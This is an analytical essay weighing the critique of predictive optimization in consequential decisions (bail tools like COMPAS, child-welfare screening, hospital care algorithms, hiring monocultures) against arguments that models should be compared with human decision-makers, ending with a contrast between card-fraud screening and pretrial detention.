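- **Prediction without benefit.** A student may be likely to drop out because of a move to another city, which tutoring won't prevent.
- **The wrong target.** The label differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- **Unrepresentative data.** The Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool leads courts to jail too many people.
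- **Limits to prediction.** A formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- **Unequal errors.** If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated model can't guarantee them equal rates of false alarms.
- **Weak appeals.** People often can't find out why a system rejected them or correct the data it used.
- **Gaming.** One proposed score for allocating kidneys gave patients a reason to neglect their health, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant.

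The list includes missing outcomes under unrepresentative data but omits label delay, although Wang and colleagues mention that lenders may wait years to learn whether a decision worked.

To test its argument, "Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 news reports, papers, web pages and other items, and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization. It then chose eight that were consequential, widespread, still in use and well documented, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the care management algorithm that predicted cost. It checked each system for all seven faults and reported at least some evidence in all 56 cases.

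In 22 of those cases, earlier research had shown the fault in that particular system. In the other 34, the evidence came from a similar system or from Wang and colleagues' own analysis. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool account for 12 of the 22, while a life insurance tool called Velogica accounts for none. Wang and colleagues fairly blame the gaps largely on secretive developers, but secrecy doesn't show that a system has a particular fault. The test also didn't measure how large each fault was, which matters because almost any label differs a little from the real aim. The test is good evidence that organisations should check high-stakes systems for all seven faults, but weaker evidence that a new system will fail.

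### Comparing models with people

Human decision-makers have many of the same faults. Judges also rely on proxies such as a defendant's past arrests, and hotline workers rarely find out what happened to the families they decided not to investigate. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that officials should ask whether a digital system works better than the human process, not whether it is perfect. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) reports that the legal scholar Aziz Huq similarly suggests that people should have a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

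Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that a large body of research favours statistical rules over human judgement. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each had. His predictions of success on parole were right 86% of the time, and his predictions of failure 51%. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for one prison psychiatrist, and 80% and 51% for another. In a later review of 136 such comparisons, statistical or other mechanical rules were better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46%, and people were substantially better in less than 6%.

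Recht thinks this result follows almost automatically from how researchers make the comparison. They give the person and the rule the same data and score both by their average success, which is what a rule fitted to past averages is designed to maximise. A person might know something that isn't in the data, such as that a keen filmgoer has just broken a leg. But the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the modern debate, argued that researchers should also check how often people are right when they make such exceptions.

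A study that scores judges and formulas by re-arrest can't show which is better at predicting crime, so the worse the label, the weaker this evidence is for using a model. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that relying on quantifiable data can change the nature of the decision, so the person and the model may no longer be deciding the same thing.

Wang and colleagues' own discussion of hip and knee replacements shows why the comparison is still necessary. An earlier proposal would have used predicted deaths to move operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to healthier ones. Under the proposal's estimates, this would have avoided 10,512 operations on people who died within a year, but postponed surgery for 38,533 who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that for every futile operation avoided, nearly four people would have lost one because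 of a wrong prediction. But this count leaves out the patients who would have received those operations instead. Their better objection is to the proposal's assumption that patients with the same risk of death would benefit equally from surgery.

Both sides want evidence before an organisation relies on a model, but Wang and colleagues want an answer to every fault. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), Coglianese and Lai instead say that officials should confirm that an algorithm improves on current practice. They also say that it needs a precisely specified goal and relevant, up-to-date data. An agency with a poor label and a two-year feedback delay would struggle to meet these conditions.

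Improvement over current practice is the more sensible requirement when somebody has to make the decision anyway, provided the organisation measures improvement by the target outcome. The organisation should also compare the model with other alternatives. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published categories, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

### Whether developers can repair the faults

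A model's target is written down, so outsiders can examine it and developers can change it. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer removed most of the measured disparity by changing the label, and nobody could have changed thousands of doctors' habits so directly.

Wang and colleagues accept that developers can address some of the faults, for example by estimating the effects of decisions or by using simpler models that people can understand. But they say each such change moves a system away from predictive optimization, and that the extra data and staff make it less of a bargain. This makes their claim about technical repairs hard to refute, since a system repaired thoroughly enough no longer counts as predictive optimization. A more useful question is whether a repaired system is still worth its cost. All four, along with Recht, have since worked with Liu and colleagues on combining prediction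 and intervention, so they evidently don't think the whole field is beyond repair.

### Shared errors and appeals

Critics also reply that a bad model can do more damage than a bad judge, because many organisations may use the same model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection every time, which is more than chance would produce. If every model had independently recommended rejecting 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have been recommended for rejection all ten times.

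Some of those people may have suited none of the jobs they applied for, but in a simulation, at least one of the vendor's models would have recommended each applicant.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm leaves more people without work. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people will miss out however employers choose. They accept that the result is different if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, as the invented lender does. If three lenders each refuse 40% of applicants independently, 6.4% of people who apply to all three will get no loan, compared with 40% if the lenders share a model and a threshold. When they share a model, none of the three will see the refused people repay, so the lenders will find it harder to discover that the model is wrong.

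A shared model can be easier to check for discrimination, as Hedden and Raghavan also argue. Bommasani and colleagues could run every applicant through every model, which nobody could do with human recruiters. Across all positions combined, the models recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the 80% level that American regulators use as a warning sign. But about 11% of the individual positions with enough data showed a significant disparity against Black applicants. Outsiders can make such checks only if they can get the data, and the vendor's researchers had published only the combined figures.

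Human judgement may reduce the effect of differences between models. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, in which the choice between two models had no detectable effect on the outcomes of the groups studied. According to the paper, this finding answers only one part of Wang and colleagues' argument and isn't a general endorsement of human oversight.

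Another difficulty is that a person appealing a decision needs to see the data, understand the reasons and reach someone with the power to correct a mistake. This takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. None of the eight systems appeared to offer adequate appeals. A defendant can at least answer a judge in court, even though the judge's thinking is also hard to inspect. An organisation could spend some of what it saves on a proper appeals process. If the model is then no longer worth using, its apparent efficiency came from denying people a hearing.

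### Who should choose the target

Even if COMPAS made errors equally often for Black and white defendants, one could still object to jailing people for crimes they haven't committed. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, uses this example to argue that fairness belongs to the whole system of decisions and not to the algorithm alone. Companies that sell hiring software, for instance, advertise that their products have passed bias audits, though a tool that scored people at random could pass one too. Narayanan knows of no such company that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance.

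Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, considers choosing the target a political decision. Machine learning needs a stated objective at the start, but officials often don't have one. In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and that they learn what they prefer only by comparing particular policies. If officials leave the objective vague, developers may choose whatever is technically convenient, although nobody authorized them to make that choice.

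Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) warn in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen the objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They also want affected communities to influence the objective before deployment. Their main example is the hospital algorithm, though they present the simulated rise in Black patients' share as what a better label would have achieved.

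That example also shows that part of the choice is technical. Whether to put the sickest patients first is a question of values, but data can help show which label measures sickness best. Specialists should advise on the label, but their expertise doesn't give them authority to choose the aim. In a court or child protection agency, that authority belongs to officials who answer to the public. A private lender has more freedom to choose its own aim, within legal limits.

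Lindblom's point suggests a way to involve those officials. Developers could train models on several labels and show whom each would select, as the hospital researchers did. Officials could then argue about actual choices, and might decide that no single label will do. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to health workers partly to recognise the risks they had taken. A ranking by predicted risk of death would have ignored those risks. Public choice also has dangers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that well-organised groups can win a better place in priority categories.

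### Card fraud and pretrial detention

The arguments on both sides have different force in different uses.

| | Card-fraud screening | Pretrial detention |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the label | Good: the cardholder usually knows who made the payment | Mixed: courts record missed hearings well, but arrests are a poor record of crime |
| Delay | Usually days or weeks | Until the hearing, or as long as two years for re-arrest |
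| Who is left unseen | People whose payments the bank blocked, unless it asks them | Everyone the judge jails |
| Cost of an error | An inconvenient refusal or a stolen sum | Time in jail for someone harmless, or a new victim |

A bank that blocks a payment can immediately text the customer to ask whether it was genuine, which recovers the missing label. Blocking the payment also doesn't change whether the customer authorised it, so a good prediction leads fairly directly to a good decision. Criminals will adapt, but the bank can detect this and retrain its model soon afterwards. Most of the objections to predictive optimization are therefore weak here. Fraud screening may not count as predictive optimization at all, since it concerns a current payment rather than a person's future.

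The case for using a predictive model is weaker if the bank freezes a whole account, because the customer may then be unable to buy food. It also doesn't extend to everything called fraud detection. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch system that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data that they had no way to challenge. Some parents ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros.

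The New York study of pretrial detention found that the model could rank defendants by risk better than judges did, but a ranking doesn't show how many people a court should jail. Narayanan describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. If someone thinks a month in jail is as bad as being burgled, jailing a person for a month to prevent one burglary is worthwhile only if that person would almost certainly have committed it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk.

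Survey answers are a rough guide to how bad jail is, and Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different results. But if the conclusion is right, it also counts against judges, who are unlikely to identify such people more reliably than a model does. If courts stopped using the model but jailed as many people, most of the harm would remain. A simpler way to reduce missed hearings is to remind defendants of their court dates. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminders alone reduced the number who failed to appear, and a reminder costs so little that a court can send one to everybody without predicting who will miss a hearing.
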